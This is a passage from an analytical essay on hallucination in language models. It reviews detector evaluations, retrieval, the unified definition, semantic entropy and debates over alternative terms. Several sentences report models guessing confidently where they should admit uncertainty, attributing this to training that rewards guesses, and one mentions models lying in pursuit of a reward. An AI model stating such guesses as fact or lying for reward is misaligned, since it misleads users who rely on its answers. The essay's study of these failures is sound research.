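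Maynez and colleagues had found the opposite in 2020, when additions were far more common than misrepresentations. A remedy that blocked outside material would have addressed most of the errors in 2020 but only about a sixth of those in the later sample. Misreadings had also become fairly rare by then, with only 3% of the claims in GPT-4's summaries unsupported.

Giving a model extra text can cause errors. In *HalluWorld*, Liu and colleagues tested models in simulated worlds where software tracks every fact, so the right answer is always known. In one small world, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to predict the effects of events. It was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% of the time with one that accurately stated the rules. In another world, even strong models sometimes relied on a signpost that contradicted what they could observe directly.

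The 42.0% comes from a single scenario, and a notice board in a game differs from a retrieved document. But Shuster and colleagues saw something similar with retrieved passages. Their best system made more errors when given 25 passages than when given five.

The table applies this to several errors.

| Error | Would retrieval help? |
|---|---|
| A wrong birthday for a little-known person | Yes, if a document gives the date |
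| A wrong college for a senator, although the training text had the right one | Probably, because the fact would be in front of the model |
| A summary that attributes an action to the wrong person | No, the model already has the article |
| Advice to walk to a car wash | No, the question contains everything needed |
| A famous meeting that never happened | Perhaps, if the search finds the two people's dates |

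The car wash example comes from Hu and colleagues, who also found that models mixed up similar scientists even when the models could state the relevant facts separately. Retrieval would at best supply facts the model could already state. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of causes and remedies, likewise reports that retrieval improves factual accuracy but concludes that reducing hallucination requires combining several kinds of remedy.

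### Inflated scores for detectors

A detector could be useful for many kinds of error even if each kind needs its own correction. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Published scores make a broadly useful detector look achievable, but two re-evaluations found that some high scores came from how researchers had built or marked the tests.

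Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, examined the marking. Many researchers label an answer a hallucination if it shares too few words with a reference answer, using a version of the ROUGE score with a threshold of 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Jane Austen" and a model replies, "The author of Pride and Prejudice was Jane Austen, who published it anonymously in 1813." The reply has 15 words, two of which match, so

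$$\text{ROUGE} = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{15} \times 1}{\frac{2}{15} + 1} \approx 0.24$$

and a correct answer counts as a hallucination. A detector that merely flagged long answers would do well under this rule.

Janiak and colleagues compared this ROUGE-based rule and a language model's verdicts with human judgements of 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed. Agreement with the human judges was 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for the language model. When they used the language model to mark the answers again, the score of a detector that relies on token probabilities fell, in the worst case, from 0.852 to 0.584. They call this a fall of 45.9%, but it is 31% of the original score.

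Not every score fell; the same detector's average for Llama rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. But with Mistral, the other model, a detector that measured only the average length of several answers scored 0.713, close to the 0.732 of the best established detector, which compares the meanings of several answers. The scores of that established detector also changed less than most under the new marking.

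The new marking also has a weakness, because it counts refusals as hallucinations. A detector can therefore gain credit for flagging "I don't know", which Kim and colleagues do not count as a hallucination.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a fault in the tests used to judge detection methods. They tried 22 methods on six sets of questions, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these four sets, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers scored 0.98, without using any information from inside the model. A more elaborate detector of their own scored 0.96 on the same set but 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

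The two remaining sets used only freely written answers. On the set of general questions, two detectors trained on labelled examples of the model's internal activity scored about 0.91. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, both scored about 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Most methods scored close to chance on RAGTruth, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, while their results table also contains a 0.78 and a 0.39.

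Such detectors may miss the errors that remain once retrieval has given a model the right document. Training on one kind of error also did little to help detect the other. In this comparison, one of the two detectors, trained on the general questions, scored 0.80 on held-out questions from the same set and 0.52 on RAGTruth.

### Remedies that helped with several kinds

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, make the strongest case for a general detector. They divide hallucinations into "data-driven" errors, which come from faulty or missing knowledge, and "reasoning-driven" errors, which arise while the model is working out its answer. Their theory starts from an inequality:

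$$\lVert u^* - u_h \rVert \le \lVert u^* - \mathbb{E}[u_h] \rVert + \lVert u_h - \mathbb{E}[u_h] \rVert$$

Here $u^*$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the correct answer, $u_h$ represents the model's answer in the same way, and $\mathbb{E}[u_h]$ is the average over many answers to the same question. The distance between the correct answer and the average stands for data-driven error, and the distance between the average and this particular answer stands for reasoning-driven error.

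The inequality is sound, but its two terms do not match those causes very well. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. That variation would make the supposed reasoning term large, although the model was probably just missing a fact. A model that always recommended walking to the car wash would have no variation between its answers, so its error would count as data-driven even though it was a failure of reasoning.

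Zeng and colleagues turned the theory into a single score by adding several measures of the model's internal behaviour. One measure had a correlation of 0.84 with results on a reading test and 0.42 with results on a mathematics test. The other measures together had correlations of 0.39 with the reading results and 0.88 with the mathematics results. The score is general because it combines measures that suit different errors.

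HalluGuard's score outperformed 11 existing detectors on tests of using supplied documents, reasoning and following instructions. Its best AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.85 with ROUGE labels but 0.72 with labels from a language model. An older detector called INSIDE scored 0.78 and 0.66 with the same two kinds of label, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured its AUROC on RAGTruth as 0.50 with a different model. They did not test HalluGuard's score, so its advantage may not hold under their conditions.

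The score also improved answers when Zeng and colleagues used it to choose between continuations. Accuracy reached 81% on the mathematics test and 71% on an instruction-following test, with reported gains of around 10% and 16% over ordinary prompting. But by their count, reasoning caused 98.1% of the errors on the mathematics test and 88.9% on the instruction-following test, so the gains are little evidence of whether the method prevents factual errors.

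Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, is more plausibly a general remedy. Liu and colleagues tested it in chess, in "gridworlds" (simple simulated rooms) and on records of software work at a computer terminal. Perception questions were about something directly visible, memory questions about earlier events, and cause questions about what would follow from an action. Uncertainty questions were about something the model could not know, and the right response was to say that it did not know. The table shows error rates without and with extended reasoning.

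| Model and setting | Perception | Memory | Cause | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, chess | 47.3% → 0.0% | 85.4% → 0.0% | 43.0% → 1.0% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chess | 33.3% → 10.7% | 31.3% → 8.3% | 49.0% → 44.0% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chess | 28.0% → 22.7% | 29.2% → 2.1% | 50.0% → 48.0% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, gridworlds | 2.8% → 1.1% | 5.0% → 6.2% | 19.7% → 24.0% | 1.1% → 1.1% |

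In chess, extended reasoning reduced every kind of error for all three models, and it almost eliminated them for GPT-5.5. Part of the gain may come from a higher token limit, since models without extended reasoning generally had only 256 tokens for an answer. In the gridworlds, extended reasoning made Sonnet better at perception but worse at predicting effects. Liu and colleagues suspect that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent intermediate steps.

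On the terminal records, more reasoning helped Sonnet with every kind of question and raised its overall accuracy from 79.2% to 86.2%. GPT-5.5 also improved overall, from 86.4% to 94.9% at its best setting, but at three of the four reasoning levels it was worse at recognising unanswerable questions than with no extended reasoning. In the main terminal test, GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 23.1% on those questions and less than 3% on every other kind. The overall error rate of 5.9% hides this difference, which one would expect if training rewards models for guessing.

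## Proposals to unify, divide or replace the term

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, which Liu and colleagues posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, argues for keeping one word for all these failures. It defines a hallucination as a false claim about some specified "world". The uneven error rates in *HalluWorld* might seem a good reason to stop using a single word. Other researchers would rather divide the errors by cause, and some want to drop the word altogether.

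### One definition for every task

Under the unified definition, anyone who calls an output a hallucination must first specify four things:

1. The *reference world*, $W$, settles what is true. It may be an article, a database or the current state of a web page. Formally, it consists of possible states, possible histories of instructions and actions, and rules about which combinations can occur.
2. The *view function*, $V$, picks out the part of that world that the model can observe.
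3. The *conflict policy*, $P$, determines which source prevails when two disagree.
4. The *truth function*, $T$, labels each claim true, false or unknown.

If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output $y$, produced in response to an input $x$, then $y$ hallucinates when

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \;\text{ such that }\; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

In other words, one false claim is enough.

In one example, a model summarises a news article about an invented company, TechCorp. According to the article, TechCorp's third-quarter revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected, and its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply problems in Southeast Asia. The model writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that Smith praised its strong performance. The reference world is the article, the model can see all of it, and under the conflict policy it takes precedence over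 any outside knowledge.

| Claim in the summary | Content of the article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $2.1 billion | The same figure | True |
| TechCorp exceeded expectations | Revenue $0.2 billion below expectations | False |
| Smith praised the strong performance | Smith's explanation of the shortfall | False |

The second claim alone makes the summary a hallucination. The third is less clear, because an executive could explain a shortfall and still praise the company. Liu and colleagues say that it contradicts her explanation, but calling it a hallucination depends on another of their assumptions, that the article is a complete account of events and anything it leaves out did not happen.

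The same assumption determines whether the year 2016 makes the Goldsmith summary a hallucination. If the BBC article is complete, the year counts as false and the summary is a hallucination, as it was for Maynez and colleagues. If the article may have left things out, the year is "unknown", and Liu and colleagues do not count unknown claims as hallucinations. Their definition can reproduce either usage, depending on whether the person applying it assumes the article is complete.

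In another example, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form that has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click Submit and tries to do so. The reference world is the page's code, which the agent can see. The attempted click implies that the page has a Submit button, so it counts as a hallucination.

The user's instruction implied the same thing, so the conflict policy matters. Liu and colleagues specify that instructions cannot override the page. If they could, the agent would have made no false claim, although the click would still have failed.

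### Errors outside the definition

Liu and colleagues exclude two other kinds of failure. In a *planning error*, the model has a correct picture of the world but chooses a poor action, as when an agent identifies both buttons correctly and then clicks "Cancel". In an *incentive error*, the model may have information that its answer is uncertain, but its training or the prompt leads it to sound confident.

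The second exclusion conflicts with the formula. When DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, it made a false claim about the world, which is a hallucination under the formula. But if Kalai and colleagues are right that training rewards such guesses, the answer is an incentive error and should not count. Liu and colleagues accept elsewhere in their paper that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world can still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. The formula is easier to apply because it requires only the output and a reference, whereas the exclusion requires evidence about the inside of the model.

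Under this definition, adversarial inputs and distribution shift are causes of error, not kinds of hallucination. If a printed patch makes a detector report a suitcase that isn't there, the attack has caused a hallucination, because the output contains a false claim about the scene. If an attack instead makes the detector miss a real stop sign, it has caused a different error, because the output contains no claim about the sign. This definition is clearer than WIRED's usage, which covered both errors.

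The definition fits translations less well. The medical sentence that Müller and colleagues' system produced for "But be subtle about it" could be true of some drug. It counts as a hallucination only if one treats every translation as also a claim about what the original sentence means. That is a reasonable reading, but Liu and colleagues leave such choices to whoever designs the test, and none of their four worked examples is a translation.

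### Whether it explains when retrieval helps

Liu and colleagues argue that their definition explains why some remedies work only on certain tasks. Retrieval enlarges the model's view, so it should help most when the reference world consists of separate facts in documents, and much less when the answer depends on the state of a program or a website. They write that retrieval "barely helps" with running code or navigating websites, but give no figures.

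The explanation fits some of the evidence. Retrieval greatly reduced errors in Shuster and colleagues' chatbot, but it can't help a model that misreads an article it already has. But the contrast between documents and programs is too simple. An agent that lists the files in a folder or reloads a page also enlarges its view, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which information from running code greatly reduced errors. Looking up a package name in a registry would also help with a coding task. The important question is whether the model receives the particular fact it lacks, and asking it doesn't require a unified definition.

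A larger view can also increase errors, as an accurate notice board did for Claude Opus 4.6 in *HalluWorld*. Liu and colleagues also presented their simulated rooms in two formats, a list of objects and a map drawn with text characters. With the map instead of the list, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 6.8% to 13.6% and GPT-5.5's from 1.1% to 3.1%. The unified definition allows for models that misread what they can see, but nobody could have predicted from it which format would cause more errors.

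The definition therefore gives researchers a common way to describe the failures, though these may still have different causes and need different remedies. Similarly, a railway can define a late train as one that arrives after its scheduled time. Managers can then compare different lines, but delays caused by snow, strikes and broken signals still need different responses.

The results of *HalluWorld* support this reading. Even the rate of one kind of error varied greatly between settings. On questions that the available information could not answer, the model Kimi K2.6 was wrong 1.9% of the time in the simulated rooms and 73.1% on the records of software work. Liu and colleagues conclude that different hallucinations come from "qualitatively distinct failure modes". This is consistent with their case for a shared definition, which they needed to compare the settings.

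The definition is most useful as a checklist for people who design tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot supply a complete reference world for open questions, and they recommend using a limited source from a known date, such as a particular copy of Wikipedia. A test would then measure agreement with that source rather than with the truth. The two can differ, as they did when Shuster and colleagues accepted Thierry Henry as the manager of Monaco.

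### Dividing errors by cause

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, argue for dividing the errors. They use "confabulation" for an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning it depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers the software uses to pick words. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

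They separate this from three other causes of false answers: misconceptions learned from the training data, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They consider it "unhelpful" to call all of these "hallucination".

Their division leads directly to a method of detection:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
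3. The program computes the entropy of the groups.

The simplest version uses the formula that Yao and colleagues applied to possible first tokens, but replaces each token's probability with the share of answers in each group. The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, about 0.69 if five give one birthday and five give another, and about 2.30 if all ten differ. A high value suggests a confabulation.

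Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that used the probabilities of the exact wording. The test counted every wrong answer, not just arbitrary ones. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a major kind of error, because a method suited only to them outperformed methods that can also detect other kinds. This is plausible but indirect, since the other methods may simply have been worse. The grouping can also fail, as when a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, and the program treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

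Dividing errors by cause helps a developer choose a repair. More retrieval may fix an arbitrary guess, while a misconception in the training data may require better data. But the cause is rarely visible in the output. An editor who finds a non-existent reference can't tell from it whether the chatbot would have invented a different one on a second attempt. Dividing errors by remedy has the same drawback, since Kim and colleagues had to reword a question up to 30 times to assign their labels.

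A general term can coexist with these divisions. Farquhar and colleagues still use "hallucination" for the broad category and argue that people adopted the word widely because it "points to an important phenomenon".

### The psychiatric objection and "confabulation"

Some psychiatrists want to replace the word. In 2023 Søren Østergaard, a professor of clinical medicine, and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a humanities computing centre, objected to it in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they consider it imprecise and potentially stigmatising. They suggest terms from logic instead, such as "non sequitur" for a conclusion that does not follow and "hasty generalization" for one based on too few cases.

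The names of logical fallacies would classify some errors better than "hallucination" does. For example, advice to walk to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away can fairly be called a non sequitur. But many errors, such as "3 July", contain no argument and so can't be classified as logical fallacies.

"Confabulation" is the most popular substitute. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out that a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. A person who confabulates produces a false memory without intending to deceive. Smith and colleagues think "confabulation" better describes a chatbot's invented details, though they concede that the word is less familiar and evocative.

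Smith and colleagues also claim that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness. This is doubtful, because patients who confabulate usually believe their false memories. They extend the metaphor by comparing a language model to the left half of the brain working without the right. They use this comparison to recommend human oversight, but one can recommend oversight without it.

Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" may not avoid stigma. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* quotes a letter that prefers "confabulation" partly because it avoids stigmatizing people who experience hallucinations. But confabulation is also a symptom, often of dementia or other severe memory loss. If naming a software fault after a symptom is disrespectful to patients, the new term may only change which patients are affected.

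de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, keep both words and use them for different systems. They call a chatbot's false answers confabulations and reserve "hallucination" for speech recognition, where software may transcribe words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or background noise. This division does sort errors, because the speech software needs better processing of the sound, while the chatbot may need retrieval or fact-checking. They stress that the resemblance to patients is in behaviour and that the underlying mechanisms are quite different.

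The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also adopted "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation among twelve risks of generative AI and treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial names for the same thing. The definition covers false content that a system presents confidently, output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts the system's earlier statements. Other writers call essentially the same errors hallucinations, so NIST has changed the name without dividing the category.

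Other technical uses are narrower and conflict with one another. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that no rewording fixes, which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' use of the word for an arbitrary answer. The table applies four definitions to the same errors.

| Error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | de Boer and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
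| A wrong target for sotorasib on some attempts, the right one on others | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| A misconception from the training data, repeated in every wording | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Two" animals on Moses's ark, though another wording brings the right answer | Only if the answer varies arbitrarily | No | Yes | Yes |

De Boer and colleagues use the question about Moses as an example of confabulation, but Kim and colleagues use the same question as an example of the category they contrast with confabulation.

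*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) applies "confabulation" to people as well. Its researchers collected false answers by having people respond to questions they could not answer. One response described a made-up flat 15% tax on withdrawals from an American retirement account. *Confabulation* (2024) notes that researchers commonly use the word interchangeably with "hallucination". Readers therefore have to check how a paper defines "confabulation", as they do with the older word.

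### "Fabrication" and "bullshit"

"Fabrication" is more useful if it keeps its narrow meaning of a specific invented item. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* counted invented findings separately from cases where a model mistook the type of scan or the part of the body. Invented findings appeared in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments, and misidentified scan types or body parts in 4.6%.

Mistaken identifications fell much more than invented findings when the models also received clinical information about the patient. The number of assessments with invented findings fell from 1,026 to 849 out of 1,260, a drop of 17%, while mistaken identifications fell from 86 to 31, a drop of 64%. The study's overall hallucination rate did not show this difference because it was identical to the rate of fabrication.

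The narrow meaning of "fabrication" leaves out the wrong birthdays and an action that a summary attributes to the wrong executive. Some researchers already use the word more loosely. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats it as another name for confabulation in short answers. That usage would extend the word to the wrong birthdays and lose the distinction between an invented item and a misplaced fact.

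"Bullshit" describes how the text is produced. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* argued for the term in 2023, and the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater did so in a journal article in 2024. The three philosophers argue that chatbots cannot be concerned with truth and that their designers built them to produce text that only appears to aim at truth.

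They rely on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes. Frankfurt wrote that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Bullshit "need not be false". If a chatbot names a birthday for each of 365 people and happens to get one right, all 365 answers are bullshit in this sense.

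The term "bullshit" has some value as a warning, because it discourages users from assuming that a correct answer came from a more reliable process than a false one. But it cannot be used to classify errors, because it covers correct answers too, and halving the number of false answers would not necessarily reduce the amount of bullshit.

Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to a system that is not an agent. The objection has force, because Frankfurt's bullshitter tries to deceive people about his purpose, and a program has no such purpose to hide. Hicks and colleagues can answer that their argument also rests on what the designers built. In that case, "bullshit" describes the product and its designers better than it describes any particular sentence.

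### Whether the word humanises software and excuses its makers

A broader objection is that words such as "hallucinate" make software seem human. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that such language oversells the systems and hides their builders' responsibility. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" instead and then try to convince somebody that it understood anything.

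Campaigners and policy researchers have made similar arguments. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) argues that humanising language lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (Brookings, 2026) warns that such language in policy can make developers and the organisations that use their systems seem less responsible.

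Bender and Inie advise people to describe what they use a system for and, where possible, its inputs and outputs. One neutral term consistent with this advice is "undesirable output". It attributes no mind to the software, and it prompts readers to ask who finds the output undesirable. But it is even broader than "hallucination", because it would also include insults, dangerous instructions, a real person's private telephone number and an unnecessary refusal to answer.

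Zimmer (2024), in *Slang Sense of "Catfishing"*, quotes Bender's objections to "hallucination" and mentions an earlier alternative, "synthesized ungrounded text". It is clumsier but more informative, because "ungrounded" at least prompts readers to ask what should have supported the text.

Some researchers defend keeping the older word. Farquhar and colleagues agree that metaphors need care but think this one identifies a real problem. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ban or replace a word that is so well established. Neither reply shows that the word is harmless, though there is little evidence on whether it is. Bender and Inie point to research in which people associated greater competence with "artificial intelligence" than with terms such as "decision support systems". That suggests names can affect trust, but "hallucination" names a fault, so it could just as easily make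 people more cautious.

A new term would also do little to show who is responsible. "The chatbot hallucinated a reference" and "The chatbot produced undesirable output" both leave out the company. "The company sold a chatbot that invents references" mentions the company, and would still do so if "hallucinates" replaced "invents". Bender and Inie make a similar point about ordinary phrases such as "ChatGPT helps the students", which also present the software as the one acting.

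Brookings sees a more practical advantage in precise descriptions, for contracts as well as policy. A hospital could hold a supplier to a limit of one non-existent paper per thousand citations, because both sides could check each citation against a library catalogue. A limit on "hallucinations", "confabulations" or "undesirable output" would be much harder to enforce unless the contract defined the term.
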